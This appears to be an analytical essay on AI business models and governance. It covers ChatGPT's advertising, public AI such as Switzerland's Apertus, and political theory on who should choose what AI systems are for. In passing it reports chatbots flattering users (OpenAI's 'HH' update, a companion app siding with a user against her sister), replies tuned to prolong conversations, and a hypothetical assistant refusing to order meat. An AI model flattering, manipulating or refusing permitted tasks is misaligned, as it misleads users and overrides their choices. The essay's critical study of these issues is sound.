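With advertising, OpenAI can earn money when a free user comes back for an extra day. Previously, the extra day used computing power and brought in nothing unless the user eventually subscribed. By August 2026, advertisers in most campaigns bid for clicks or for results such as purchases. Suppose a retailer pays $2 a click and 3 per cent of people click on its advertisement for washing machines. A five-minute conversation about washing machines then earns 6 cents on average, while a two-hour conversation about a divorce may earn nothing, because OpenAI tries to keep advertisements out of emotionally sensitive conversations.

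Unlike a companion app funded by advertising, OpenAI gains less from long conversations than from people who return often and use ChatGPT for shopping. OpenAI told AdExchanger in June that about 20 per cent of questions to ChatGPT have direct commercial intent, and that others, such as when to take the family to the Alps, might lead to a purchase later. OpenAI therefore has less reason than such an app to prolong conversations with lonely people, but more reason to encourage people to use ChatGPT when making decisions about money.

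### From a pilot to a platform

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the test, which began on 9 February and later expanded. By late March, OpenAI reported no impact on its measures of consumer trust and said that few people were dismissing the advertisements, but it gave no figures and did not explain how it measures trust. A low dismissal rate could mean that people find the advertisements useful, or that they don't notice a small box at the bottom of the screen. Less than seven weeks is also a short trial, given that Facebook's removal of quality signals looked good after a month and bad after two years.

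At first the advertisers were the less satisfied party. They bought in quickly but complained that they couldn't tell whether the advertisements worked. AdNews' *Advertisers say ChatGPT Ads have closed the measurement gap* (2026) describes the tools and the cost-per-click pricing that OpenAI added in response. Its executives were meanwhile telling everybody that users' experience came first and advertisers' returns second, according to Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S.*

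By the end of August, tens of thousands of advertisers were using the system in more than 40 countries. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put revenue at an annual pace of $1 billion. In September the company began testing Sponsored Agents, which let someone who clicks on an advertisement chat with a business's own AI agent inside ChatGPT. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the company's assurance that these conversations are separate from ChatGPT's independent answers. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced advertisements with pictures, at first for people waiting for ChatGPT to make an image, and reported 1.2 billion weekly users.

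OpenAI has also expanded the system behind the advertisements. In January it planned to choose them based on the current conversation, and by the February launch it was also using past chats and past responses to advertisements. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that uses several messages to infer what a user wants and runs the auction between advertisers. Businesses can now send OpenAI their sales data so it can learn which advertisements led to a purchase. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists early results reported by partners, including that WeightWatchers paid 15.3 per cent less per new customer than it typically did through search advertising. The partners reporting these results help sell or measure the advertisements, so they had little reason to publicise failures.

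Most of this is consistent with the wording of the January principles. A sponsored agent is labeled and runs in a separate conversation, so ChatGPT's answers can stay independent while a second chatbot tries to sell the user something. Advertisers send sales data to OpenAI, and the promise was about data going from OpenAI to advertisers. "Custom audiences", which usually means groups of people drawn from an advertiser's own customer list, are harder to reconcile with a February promise to prevent narrow targeting.

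ChatGPT's advertising revenue is growing quickly but is still far below OpenAI's forecast for 2030. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in early December that annualized advertising revenue had reached $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the $3 billion figure may be a seasonal peak. In April, OpenAI had given investors a forecast of $2.5 billion for the whole of 2026 and $100 billion for 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If the annualized figure stayed below $1 billion until September, below $2 billion until December and at $3 billion since, advertising will bring in at most about $1.3 billion this year. That shortfall would give OpenAI a reason to add more advertisements.

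### Who pays for the people who don't pay?

OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it widens access. Most people will not or cannot pay for a subscription, and running large models is expensive. Advertising lets the company give free users better models and higher limits. People who dislike the advertisements can pay to remove them, or use the free version without them and get fewer messages a day. Commercial radio gives this argument some support, since its listeners paid nothing.

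Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues the opposite. It gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertisers would look into stress, habits and surroundings, while one with advertisers would have a reason to consider whether it could sell the user something. Anthropic accepts that advertisements can be kept separate from the answers, as OpenAI's are, but thinks they would still push a company to get people to spend more time with its assistant and return more often. It also expects any limits on advertising to loosen, because advertising tends to expand once it is part of a company's revenue targets.

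OpenAI's expansion since February fits that last prediction so far. The argument about incentives is less decisive than it looks, because subscriptions also reward return visits. A subscriber who stops opening Claude will probably cancel. Anthropic also charges many customers by how much they use its models, so it earns more when a model writes more. Businesses that check their bills will resist paying for padding, particularly if they follow Friar's advice and count the cost of each successful task, but a household on a flat subscription has no usage bill to check. Anthropic doesn't say in the post which success measures it uses in place of engagement.

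Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who had worked on how the company built and priced its models, resigned in the week the advertising test began. In a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted, she wrote that she did not consider advertising unethical and that it could keep AI from becoming a product for the rich, since the top subscriptions cost $200 or more a month. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's principles but worried about later ones, because the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules." She cited Facebook, which once promised users a vote on changes to its policies and later abolished the votes. She thought the stakes were higher with ChatGPT because people had told it about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts, believing it had nothing to sell them.

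Hitzig also suggested that OpenAI was already pursuing daily users by making its model more flattering. The 5 per cent target supports the claim that OpenAI was pursuing daily users, but the public record does not show that it made the model more flattering for that purpose. According to that record, the flattery came from training on users' ratings, and managers then allowed it because the test results looked good. Nobody has shown that advertisements have influenced ChatGPT's answers, but ten months is a short time to test a prediction about gradual erosion, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

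She proposed three alternatives. Businesses that use AI to do work they once paid people for could pay a surcharge to fund free access, much as American telephone companies pay into a fund for rural service. OpenAI could keep advertising but give independent experts and users' representatives binding authority over how it uses conversations. Finally, a trust or cooperative could control the data on users' behalf, as the Swiss cooperative MIDATA does for its members' health records.

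The surcharge would have been small at first. Jeong Seung-pil (2026), writing for the South Korean news site iNews24, compared OpenAI's advertising revenue, which was running at $1 billion a year in August, with about $40 billion for the whole company. Advertising was therefore 2.5 per cent of the total, and a 2.6 per cent surcharge on everything else OpenAI sold would have raised the same amount if no customers had left. Some would have left, because Anthropic and Google sell similar services. Telephone companies could lose customers in the same way, which is why the law requires them to pay into their fund. A surcharge could not easily replace the $100 billion that OpenAI hopes to earn from advertising in 2030.

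These figures are also relevant to the most common reply to Anthropic, that a firm selling to businesses gives up little by refusing advertisements. Hitzig herself noted that Claude has a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and a completely different revenue strategy. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company earned that sum in the first half of 2026 from metered use and subscriptions, with no advertising. The reply is a fair comment on how much credit Anthropic deserves, but it doesn't weaken the argument about incentives, which doesn't depend on how much Anthropic has to lose. The reply also applies to OpenAI more than one might expect, since 97.5 per cent of its revenue in August came from sources other than advertising.

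Anthropic's pledge isn't permanent either. Hitzig summarised it as a promise never to run advertisements, but the company said it might revisit the decision and promised only to be open about its reasons if it does. Its October filing to sell shares to the public showed no plans for advertising, and Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* reported in November that it still ruled out advertisements in Claude. The article suggests that the share sale and the company's heavy financial commitments could test its position. According to Rijo, Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing power. But it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it is under no immediate pressure.

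### What OpenAI could still reverse

OpenAI withdrew HH within days, and the reward signal behind it was evidently no harder to change. OpenAI could stop the advertising almost as quickly. Stopping it in August would have cost the company 2.5 per cent of its revenue, and advertisers who bought clicks in ChatGPT could have bought them elsewhere.

If OpenAI's advertising forecasts come true, changing course will become more expensive with delay, as the subsidy does in Arthur's model. Suppose a franker chatbot would reduce ChatGPT's use by 5 per cent, and advertising revenue fell in proportion. At August's pace, OpenAI would lose $50 million a year, which a company of its size could absorb in exchange for users' trust. At the pace it forecasts for 2030, it would lose $5 billion a year.

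The return measure has lasted longest, staying in use through HH, the switch to GPT-5 and bereaved families' lawsuits against the company. It doesn't meet the definition of lock-in, though, because there is no sign that executives wanted to drop it and found the change too difficult. The researchers who questioned it in 2023 were not running the product. Since then, the argument inside OpenAI seems to have been about how much weight to give return visits relative to the judgment of staff who talk to the model.

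The way OpenAI pays for ChatGPT is better evidence of path dependence. The company gave the chatbot away to hundreds of millions of people before it had decided how to fund it. That audience was expensive to serve and attractive to advertisers. Anthropic, with far fewer consumers, had no such audience. Altman's description of advertising as a last resort suggests that he would once have preferred another source of income. It is hard to say whether a workable one existed, because OpenAI has not published what its free users cost.

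Outsiders could test part of this without access to the company's memos. ChatGPT shows advertisements to free users but not to Plus subscribers. If the free version became steadily more flattering than the paid one while both ran on the same model, that would be good evidence that advertising had begun to change the product.

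## Alternative purposes: public infrastructure and tools for workers

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and defined the term as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg proposed a rival purpose in an open letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that others in the industry wanted to use superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to automate all valuable work centrally, leaving humanity to live on "a dole of its output." He said Meta would instead give everyone a personal system to help them pursue their own goals.

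### What would each purpose measure?

The charter's definition suggests an obvious measure of success, the share of paid tasks that AI does better than people. In September 2025, OpenAI built a test close to this called GDPval, which uses tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which is which. This fits the claim that the framing determines the measure. The measure also leaves out unpaid work. Caring for a parent at home, for example, counts towards GDP only if the carer is paid.

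Zuckerberg's purpose is harder to measure. Meta could ask people what they wanted to achieve and check six months later whether they had done it. The letter proposes no measure, but it predicts that people will spend less time in productivity software and more time "creating and connecting," often through glasses that see and hear what their wearers do. Time spent connecting is close to what Meta already sells to advertisers, so Meta could easily end up using Facebook's existing measures for this purpose.

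The two companies' statements have since moved closer together. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) kept OpenAI's mission but left out the phrase about economically valuable work. Like Zuckerberg, he wrote about empowering everyone to achieve their goals. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes a key long-term role for people as "deciding what is worth doing," which differs somewhat from living on a dole. The old charter was still on the company's website in June 2026. A company can easily rewrite its stated purpose, so its tests and staff targets are better evidence of what it is pursuing.

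### Replacing workers or helping them

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argues that the charter's goal would be wrong even if OpenAI achieved it, because it treats today's list of valuable work as fixed. Programming and financial modelling are well paid now but would have meant nothing to most people a century ago, and a developer who concentrates on copying existing jobs may neglect tools that create new ones. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson similarly argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that if the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated all the work of ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and tunics but no vaccines.

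Siddarth and colleagues also argue that human parity is the least rewarding target for AI, because machines do workers the most harm for the least benefit when they are about as good as people. Suppose a support agent costs a firm $10 per customer problem and would lose $2 per problem if replaced, because her next-best job pays less. A chatbot that costs $9.50 would save the firm 50 cents, leaving the firm and the agent $1.50 worse off together. A chatbot that costs $3 would save the firm $7, enough to compensate her and have $5 left over.

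Taxes can make this worse. Daron Acemoglu and two other economists estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 per cent, but equipment and software at only about 5 per cent. At those rates, a worker who costs $80 before tax costs the firm at least $100, while software that costs $90 before tax costs it $94.50. The firm therefore buys the software, even though the software uses more resources than the worker.

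Siddarth and colleagues rely on historical evidence from Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Between 1947 and 1987, new tasks for American workers roughly made up for the tasks that machines took over. After that, machines took over tasks faster and new ones appeared more slowly. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50 to 70 per cent of the rise in wage inequality to automation. The figures show how automation can affect wages, but little of that automation used what people now call AI, so they don't predict the effects of language models. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that the outcome depends on who has a say in choosing the machines, much as Noble did about machine tools.

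The argument's weak point is the claim that chasing general intelligence crowds out tools that help people. Siddarth and colleagues' main example of a better approach is AlphaFold, which helps medical researchers by predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind, one of the three laboratories they criticise, built it. Brynjolfsson's own research offers another counterexample. He and two colleagues studied about 5,000 customer support agents whose employer gave them an assistant that suggested replies. The agents solved about 15 per cent more problems an hour, and beginners gained the most. The assistant used a GPT model from OpenAI, whose charter sets the goal of outperforming people.

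That study also shows how hard it is to separate helping workers from replacing them. If the number of customer problems stays the same, a firm whose agents work 15 per cent faster needs 13 per cent fewer agents. The bad period around human parity may be short if the chatbot's cost falls from $9.50 to $3 within two years, but the agent still loses her $2 unless somebody makes the firm share its savings.

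The distinction may still matter for jobs. In 2025 Brynjolfsson and two other colleagues used American payroll records to compare occupations by how much AI could affect them. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. The fall came mostly in occupations where people used AI to automate work rather than assist with it. The study wasn't an experiment, and hiring in technology had also slowed for other reasons.

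Siddarth and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the dominant approach "consistently fails to deliver on its promise of prosperity." That claim was easier to make before ChatGPT, but it is not yet clear whether their warning about who will receive the gains was right. Some people inside the industry share their preference for collaboration. James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, asks with Autor in *A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) why developers fixate on automation.

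A developer that took this preference seriously would need a different test, one that scores the worker and the AI together. Suppose a nurse alone gets 70 diagnoses out of 100 right and an AI alone gets 60. One improvement raises the AI's own score to 75, and the nurse and AI together get 76. Another leaves the AI's own score at 60 but makes it better at pointing out what the nurse has missed, and together they get 85. The first improvement would score higher on a test of the AI by itself, such as GDPval.

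### Switzerland's public model

Siddarth and colleagues argue that "we are not locked into this trajectory." Several governments are now paying for alternatives, usually called public AI, which means models, computing power or services that the state funds and governs as public infrastructure. Switzerland has gone further than most by building its own language model.

Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the model Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The model's technical lead, Imanol Schlag, called it "built for the public good" in EPFL's *Apertus*. The team published the training data and code along with the model, so outsiders can check how it works and rebuild it.

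*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger version of the model has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and was trained on text in 1,811 languages. The main run used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips for a total of about 6 million chip-hours, and took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ calculations. Meta had reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly six times as many, for a model it released a year earlier. The leading companies have since stopped publishing such figures.

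The Swiss AI Initiative's funding is tiny by the industry's standards. The ETH Board, which oversees Switzerland's federal universities, gave it CHF 20 million for 2025–2028, according to the board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. OpenAI was burning about $22 million a day in 2025, so the four-year grant would have covered little more than a day of that.

The initiative also received more than 10 million chip-hours on Alps, the CSCS supercomputer. Wikipedia's *Alps (supercomputer)* puts the machine's price at about CHF 100 million and its 2024 operating budget at CHF 37 million. If Alps lasts five years and its 10,752 Nvidia chips never sit idle, an hour on one chip costs about CHF 0.60, and the main training run cost about CHF 3.6 million. Idle time, failed runs and salaries would raise the actual cost.

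Researchers govern most of this. According to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, the two universities created the Swiss National AI Institute to run the initiative. Scientists apply to the institute for computing time. The third round distributed 8.5 million chip-hours, partly for uses "of critical societal importance," according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative – 4th Call for Large Projects*. Apertus's main run alone took about 60 per cent of the initial 10 million hours. The project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledges that people disagree about how much computing time Apertus should get.

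By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, though that figure doesn't measure how many people use it. Lavrovsky knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate confidential documents without sending them to a commercial provider. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* describes a newsroom in Basel that uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts, and medical researchers who have built on it.

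Apertus is also clearly weaker than the best private models. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that often prefers Apertus for translation, estimated that Apertus was two years behind the leading American models at launch. The Zurich agency Liip tested it for answering residents' questions. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, did better but still lagged on faithfulness, which means that official sources support every part of an answer. This is close to the GOV.UK team's first criterion. Liip has not yet used Apertus for clients. A public purpose also doesn't guarantee better behaviour. In the Apertus team's own tests, its models were worse at recognising subtly toxic text than every open-weight rival (models that anyone can download, usually without their training data).

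The team replies that Apertus is meant as a foundation for others to build on, not as a competitor to ChatGPT. SATW's *Compliant by design* adds that the project trains specialists, because few students elsewhere get to work on a modern model. These aims are reasonable, but a programme that can point to downloads, trained students, national independence or a good translation service can always claim some success, so taxpayers will struggle to tell when it has failed.

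### What other governments buy

Most other public programmes pay for computing power and let somebody else decide what to do with it.

In March 2024, India approved about $1.25 billion over five years for a national AI programme. Private firms supply the chips, more than 38,000 by late 2025, and the government subsidises their use so that start-ups and researchers pay less than a dollar an hour. Officials choose which companies get help to train models, with an emphasis on Indian languages. Government announcements cite the number of chips more often than any other figure, but it measures what the programme provides, not whether anybody is better off.

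In the United States, an official task force recommended in 2023 that the government spend $2.6 billion over six years on a shared research resource. Congress had not approved the money by the end of 2025. The National Science Foundation has run a smaller pilot since January 2024, partly on chips and cloud credits donated by companies including Nvidia and Microsoft, and has supported several hundred research projects. California passed a law in 2025 to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but the work depends on later funding. The European Union had chosen 19 supercomputing sites as "AI factories" by October 2025, and wants to build up to five much larger ones, each with around 100,000 chips, about nine times the number of Nvidia chips in Alps.

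Some Americans want a full public option, a government service that people can choose over private ones. Alex Pascal and Ganesh Sitaraman proposed in 2024 that the federal government build its own data centres and models and employ the staff to run them. Joshua Tan, who leads a non-profit service that gives people outside Switzerland access to Apertus, compares public AI to "highways, water, or electricity." But public ownership of a model might not determine what people use it for, just as a highway authority doesn't choose where people drive.

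### Does a public owner change the goal?

Public ownership of Apertus made the most difference to what went into the model. The team removed text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training by January 2025, including pages copied before the owners objected. It also skipped some of the words in each passage when scoring the model's predictions during training, to prevent the model from memorising whole passages. About 40 per cent of the training text is in languages other than English, compared with an estimated 10 per cent for typical models. One of these languages, Romansh, has perhaps 60,000 speakers, nearly all of whom also speak German, so an advertiser has little reason to pay for its inclusion.

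Some of these choices have drawbacks. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, the national programme that adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Ibrahim that a fully open model cannot use some data and performs worse as a result.

The public owner has much less influence over what the model is for. Apertus's licence allows commercial use, so a company could build an advertising-funded companion on it and reward it for long conversations. Conversely, GOV.UK Chat uses a private company's model for a public purpose. A language model's purpose and success measure therefore come mainly from whoever offers the service. A government can get a chatbot that explains tax rules well by setting the right criteria, without owning the model. It might want to own the model for other reasons, such as keeping confidential documents in the country or not depending on a foreign supplier.

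Public developers can also adopt the private sector's proxies. Since September 2026 people have been able to select Apertus in Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss company Proton, and send feedback that the Apertus team will use to improve the model. The chats stay private. In Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026), Schlag calls this feedback the one ingredient open models had lacked. But ratings from satisfied users also made OpenAI's HH update so flattering. The Apertus team has no advertisers and no target for daily users, so it should find it easier to ignore a misleading rating if it tests for flattery separately.

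Critics of public AI worry more about a government that shapes what people read. The Apertus team trained the model to reflect constitutional values on controversial topics, and a less scrupulous government could use the same method to promote party slogans. The Swiss arrangement offers some protection because anyone can inspect the training data, and an organisation that runs the model on its own computers doesn't reveal its questions to the state. The model can also be used to scrutinise politicians, as the Basel newsroom does when it looks for inconsistencies between what they said and what they later did. However, most people will never inspect anything and will use whatever version they are given.

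A state can also control a model it doesn't own. China's 2023 rules require private companies' chatbots to uphold "core socialist values." Independent management and open data probably affect state control more than who paid for the chips.

### What a late start costs

If a government waits, entry may become cheaper or much more expensive, depending on whether it wants a fixed ability or the newest model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that today's best model costs $300 million to train, the cost of matching any given ability falls by two thirds a year, and the cost of the newest model triples each year. After two years, matching today's best model would cost about $33 million, but matching the newest one would cost $2.7 billion. This difference illustrates why Ticino's translation service was a realistic project and a Swiss ChatGPT was not. For a fixed task, a late entrant can also start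 from a model someone else has published, as AI Singapore did.

Chips are the most obvious dependency. Alps is an American machine with American chips, and PSI's *Merlin-7* reports that shortages later pushed Nvidia's prices to twice what CSCS had paid. Although the computer is publicly owned, running it still required a private company's help after the purchase. Hernández-Cano and colleagues adapted Nvidia's software to train Apertus, and a fault in one of its drivers made the machine's speed unpredictable until engineers turned off the feature responsible. A memory problem needed a driver update that only the supplier could provide.

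Running a popular service is a separate problem from training a model. CSCS told Computer Weekly that "subsidies don't scale." Even a partner that pays its full costs at CSCS is using equipment that taxpayers have subsidised, and CSCS cannot allow commercial activity on it. If millions of people wanted to use Apertus every day, another organisation would have to serve them. Swisscom, the telecoms company, already offers it to business customers, and Proton offers it in Lumo. A country without such companies might have to rent from the American cloud providers it had hoped to avoid.

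Users' habits may also make it harder to switch to public AI. Ticino has moved its translation work, but a person with years of conversations stored in ChatGPT has more to lose by switching. It is too early to tell how much this matters, because Apertus is worse at many tasks, and preferring a better product isn't lock-in. There would be stronger evidence of lock-in if a public assistant gave equally good answers and people said in surveys that they preferred it, but they still stayed where their history was. In that case, a rule that made companies hand over that history in a usable form might do more for public AI than another supercomputer.

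## Arguments over who should choose the problem

Swiss taxpayers paid for Apertus, but researchers at two universities made most of the decisions about it, so public ownership changed who chose while leaving most of the public without a say. Whether that is objectionable depends on what entitles a person to choose. Political theorists have argued for decades about who should get a vote on what. Newer writing on AI is mostly about whose values a system should follow once somebody has decided to build it, so its arguments have to be extended somewhat to cover the choice of problem. Gabriel (2020) does raise that choice at the end of *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, where he writes that no particular form of AI is inevitable, so technologists have to decide what they want to build and why.

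### The developer's right to choose

The case for leaving the decision to developers starts from ownership. A company that pays for the chips and the engineers may build what it likes within the law, much as a novelist may write what she likes, and nobody has to use the result. The philosopher Robert Nozick defended this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that a decision can affect you deeply and still belong to someone else. If four men propose to the same woman, her answer will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it.

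Milton Friedman's 1970 essay on the social responsibility of business adds a free-enterprise argument. He thought executives should make money for shareholders within the rules, because those who spend company money on social causes are in effect taxing people without having been elected. This argument supports a firm that sells whatever AI companion people will pay for. It is awkward for executives who say they are building AI for humanity's benefit, unless their investors agreed to that aim when they invested.

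Developers can also argue that they should choose the problem because they know what their models can do and where they fail. But knowing how to build a companion app doesn't tell them whether lonely people should have one. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) separates the technical problem of making a system follow norms from the problem of choosing them. A company could hire ethicists to choose the norms, but ethicists disagree, and nobody has a reliable way to show which of them is right.

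Nozick's example also involves only five people, while ChatGPT has more than a billion users. In a later essay, Gabriel argues that when AI becomes part of the institutions that shape citizens' lives, its operators owe the public a justification and must give particular attention to the worst-off.

A defender of developers can answer that a company forces nothing on people who can go elsewhere. Steingrüber and Baum give the example of an assistant that refuses to order meat. It coerces its user no more than a vegan supermarket does, provided the user can easily buy meat another way. If that assistant became the standard way to shop, the refusal would start to look like coercion by whoever set its rules. The developer's right to choose therefore depends partly on how easily people can switch. That right is fairly secure when the product is a companion app with a dozen rivals, but much weaker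 when it is a chatbot that claimants must use to get answers from a benefits office.

### Letting users decide

If the developer's choice is acceptable because users can leave, perhaps the users are the ones choosing. The economist Ludwig von Mises compared the market to a democracy in which every penny is a ballot. Markets have an advantage over elections because they can also give a minority what it wants. If 5 per cent of people want a blunt chatbot and most want a polite one, a vote would give everyone the polite one, but a company might still sell the blunt one.

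The comparison is weaker for a free product, because advertisers pay for it. Users also have to choose whole products. Suppose a nurse values accurate answers at 10 points and frank ones at 3. One app is accurate but flattering, so it is worth 10 to her. The only other app is frank but half as accurate, so it is worth 5 + 3 = 8. She picks the first app, and the company sees no sign that she would have liked it to be franker.

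Network effects also weaken a single user's threat to leave, since friends who share characters and files would have to move together.

A product can also harm people who never use it. When a companion app assures a user that she was right to quarrel with her sister, the sister loses an apology she might have received, and she can't respond by cancelling an account because she doesn't have one. Economists usually recommend a tax or a regulation for harms like this, which lets someone other than the users decide.

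Products can also shape the preferences that people use to judge them. Kirk and colleagues found that a relationship-seeking chatbot made people want AI companionship more, so that desire is poor evidence that the chatbot was a good idea. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's related point that people with few opportunities learn to want less. Someone with no friends nearby may rate an AI companion highly because they have stopped expecting anything better.

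Mises's side can reasonably reply that schools, parents and advertisements shape everyone's tastes, so an official allowed to ignore a wish because of where it came from could ignore almost any wish. A fairer test might be whether the person still stands by the wish after learning how the product encouraged it.

### Is welfare a paternalistic goal?

OpenAI's staff had a version of this argument in 2020, when some of them said that adults should be free to use Replika as they liked. On this view, someone who stays in a conversation for two hours has shown how she wants to spend her evening, and a company that cuts her off for her own good treats her like a child. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel them. A company that tries to protect its users' welfare also has to define it. A late conversation that is bad for the nurse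 may be good for a widower, and a company with a billion users could impose one idea of a good life on all of them.

Gabriel finds several problems with treating behaviour as the guide. People want things that harm them, sometimes because of addiction or ignorance. They also have wishes about how others should live, which a system could satisfy only by restricting them. Many different goals would also explain the same behaviour, so a system can't infer someone's goals from a log of their choices.

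Gabriel thinks people disagree less about well-being than one might expect, since most accept that it includes health, security, education and relationships. That agreement is enough to establish that five hours' sleep before an early shift is bad for the nurse, but a company can't use it to decide whether she should have spent the evening chatting or watching television. Gabriel doesn't base his argument on well-being, because something can be in one person's interest and still be unfair to someone else.

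The usual reply to the charge of paternalism is that choosing any success measure takes a side. No user asked Chai to choose replies by whether they kept the conversation going. A company that does so counts what the nurse does at eleven at night but ignores what she would say about it the next morning. It is influencing her evening, just as it would be if it aimed to get her to bed.

I think this reply refutes the claim that engagement is neutral, but it doesn't show that welfare is the right goal or that every measure interferes equally.

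A ten o'clock lock takes an option away from her, but a reply chosen to prolong the conversation leaves her free to close the app.

Much of the dispute disappears when users set the goal themselves. If a nurse asks at breakfast for an app to stop at 9.20, a company that complies respects her choice and protects her sleep. But few people adjust such controls, so the company still has to pick a default for everyone else, which requires some view of what the app is for.

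### A say for everyone affected

The sister's complaint suggests that more people should have a say in choosing the problem. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) states the idea that if a collective decision affects you, you should be able to influence it. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) traces the idea's appeal to a basic intuition about what democracy is good for: without a say, people are subject to forces they can hardly control.

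The political philosopher Robert Goodin is one of the principle's best-known defenders. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, he explains why democracies came to define their electorates by territory. Neighbours used to be the people who affected one another most often, most deeply and in the most ways, so living nearby was a good proxy for having a stake. Trade and modern communications have made it a poor one. A San Francisco company's decision about its chatbot may matter more to a teenager in Manila than to the people across the street from its office.

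Somebody still has to decide who votes. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* quotes the theorist Frederick Whelan's argument that democracy is a way for a group to make decisions, so it can't be used to decide who belongs to the group in the first place. Who should vote may also depend on the result. Parents of teenagers have a large stake if a companion app admits teenagers, but most have none if it doesn't. In a 2007 article Goodin concluded that the only consistent answer was to include everyone any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything.

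Some theorists would instead give a vote only to the people a rule binds. That would leave most outsiders with no say over a companion app, since its maker can't pass laws. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) compares these principles and finds that neither solves every case.

People also have unequal stakes. Suppose the nurse has 9 points at stake in how a companion app works and 1 in how a tax chatbot works, while an accountant has the reverse. A council that governs both can fairly give them one vote each, because each has 10 points at stake in total. A council for the companion app alone would give them equal votes even though the nurse has nine times as much at stake. Goodin sees the same difficulty with school boards and water boards, and it would apply to any body set up to oversee a single AI product.

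*The All Affected Principle*, by Angell and Huseby, discusses several ways to weight the votes. One is by each person's stake in the decision. Another is to give everyone the same total voting power to spread across decisions as they like, so the nurse could use most of hers on the companion. Goodin warns that if officials simply ask people how much they have at stake, people will exaggerate to get more votes.

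A large electorate does not always choose well either. Steingrüber and Baum discuss Condorcet's jury theorem, which has been popular with advocates of democracy. If each voter independently has a 55 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always. If each voter's chance is 45 per cent, the larger group is almost always wrong. The theorem also requires voters to judge independently, which they would not do if they all asked the same chatbot. Finally, it assumes that the question has a right answer, and many people favour a vote because they doubt that it does.

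Goodin would answer Nozick that the all-affected principle covers only matters that people ought to settle by voting, and that some decisions, such as a marriage proposal, belong to a private sphere. It is hard to decide whether a company's choice of product is more like a proposal or a law, and the principle doesn't help. It also needs a supplement for those who can't vote at all. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, mentions future generations, whom somebody else would have to represent.

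### A fair procedure among people who disagree

Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, worries less about the list of voters than about how people with different values could accept a common answer. He borrows from the philosopher John Rawls the idea that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to live. Even a developer who had found the true moral theory couldn't persuade everyone of it by argument, so building it into a powerful system would impose it on them. Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles, and considers three:

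- *Overlapping consensus.* People agree on a principle for different reasons, as religious and secular people both support human rights. The rights with the widest support mostly forbid things, however, so they give little guidance on what to build.
- *The veil of ignorance.* People imagine choosing rules without knowing who they will turn out to be. For a companion app, you might be the nurse, the widower, the sister or a shareholder. Gabriel expects people in this position to want safety and human control, and perhaps priority for the worst-off.
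- *Voting and discussion.* People endorse the principles themselves, which gives the result a legitimacy that a good argument alone can't.

He also expects people behind the veil to choose different principles for a personal assistant, a company's consumer service and a system that helps run schools or welfare. This leaves open the earlier decision about which of these a system will be, which determines the principles that apply to it. A fair procedure that began only after that decision would not cover the problem framing.

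Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, apply the argument to the popular formula that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless. They find the formula incomplete, and they think its supporters justify it in the wrong way because those supporters don't take seriously the need to justify a system's conduct to the people it influences. For example, an app can be helpful to the nurse even if no one has decided how much her sister's side of the story should count. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly recommends settling conflicts between users and society through principles reached by fair public deliberation, and expresses the hope that people will develop more participatory ways of doing this.

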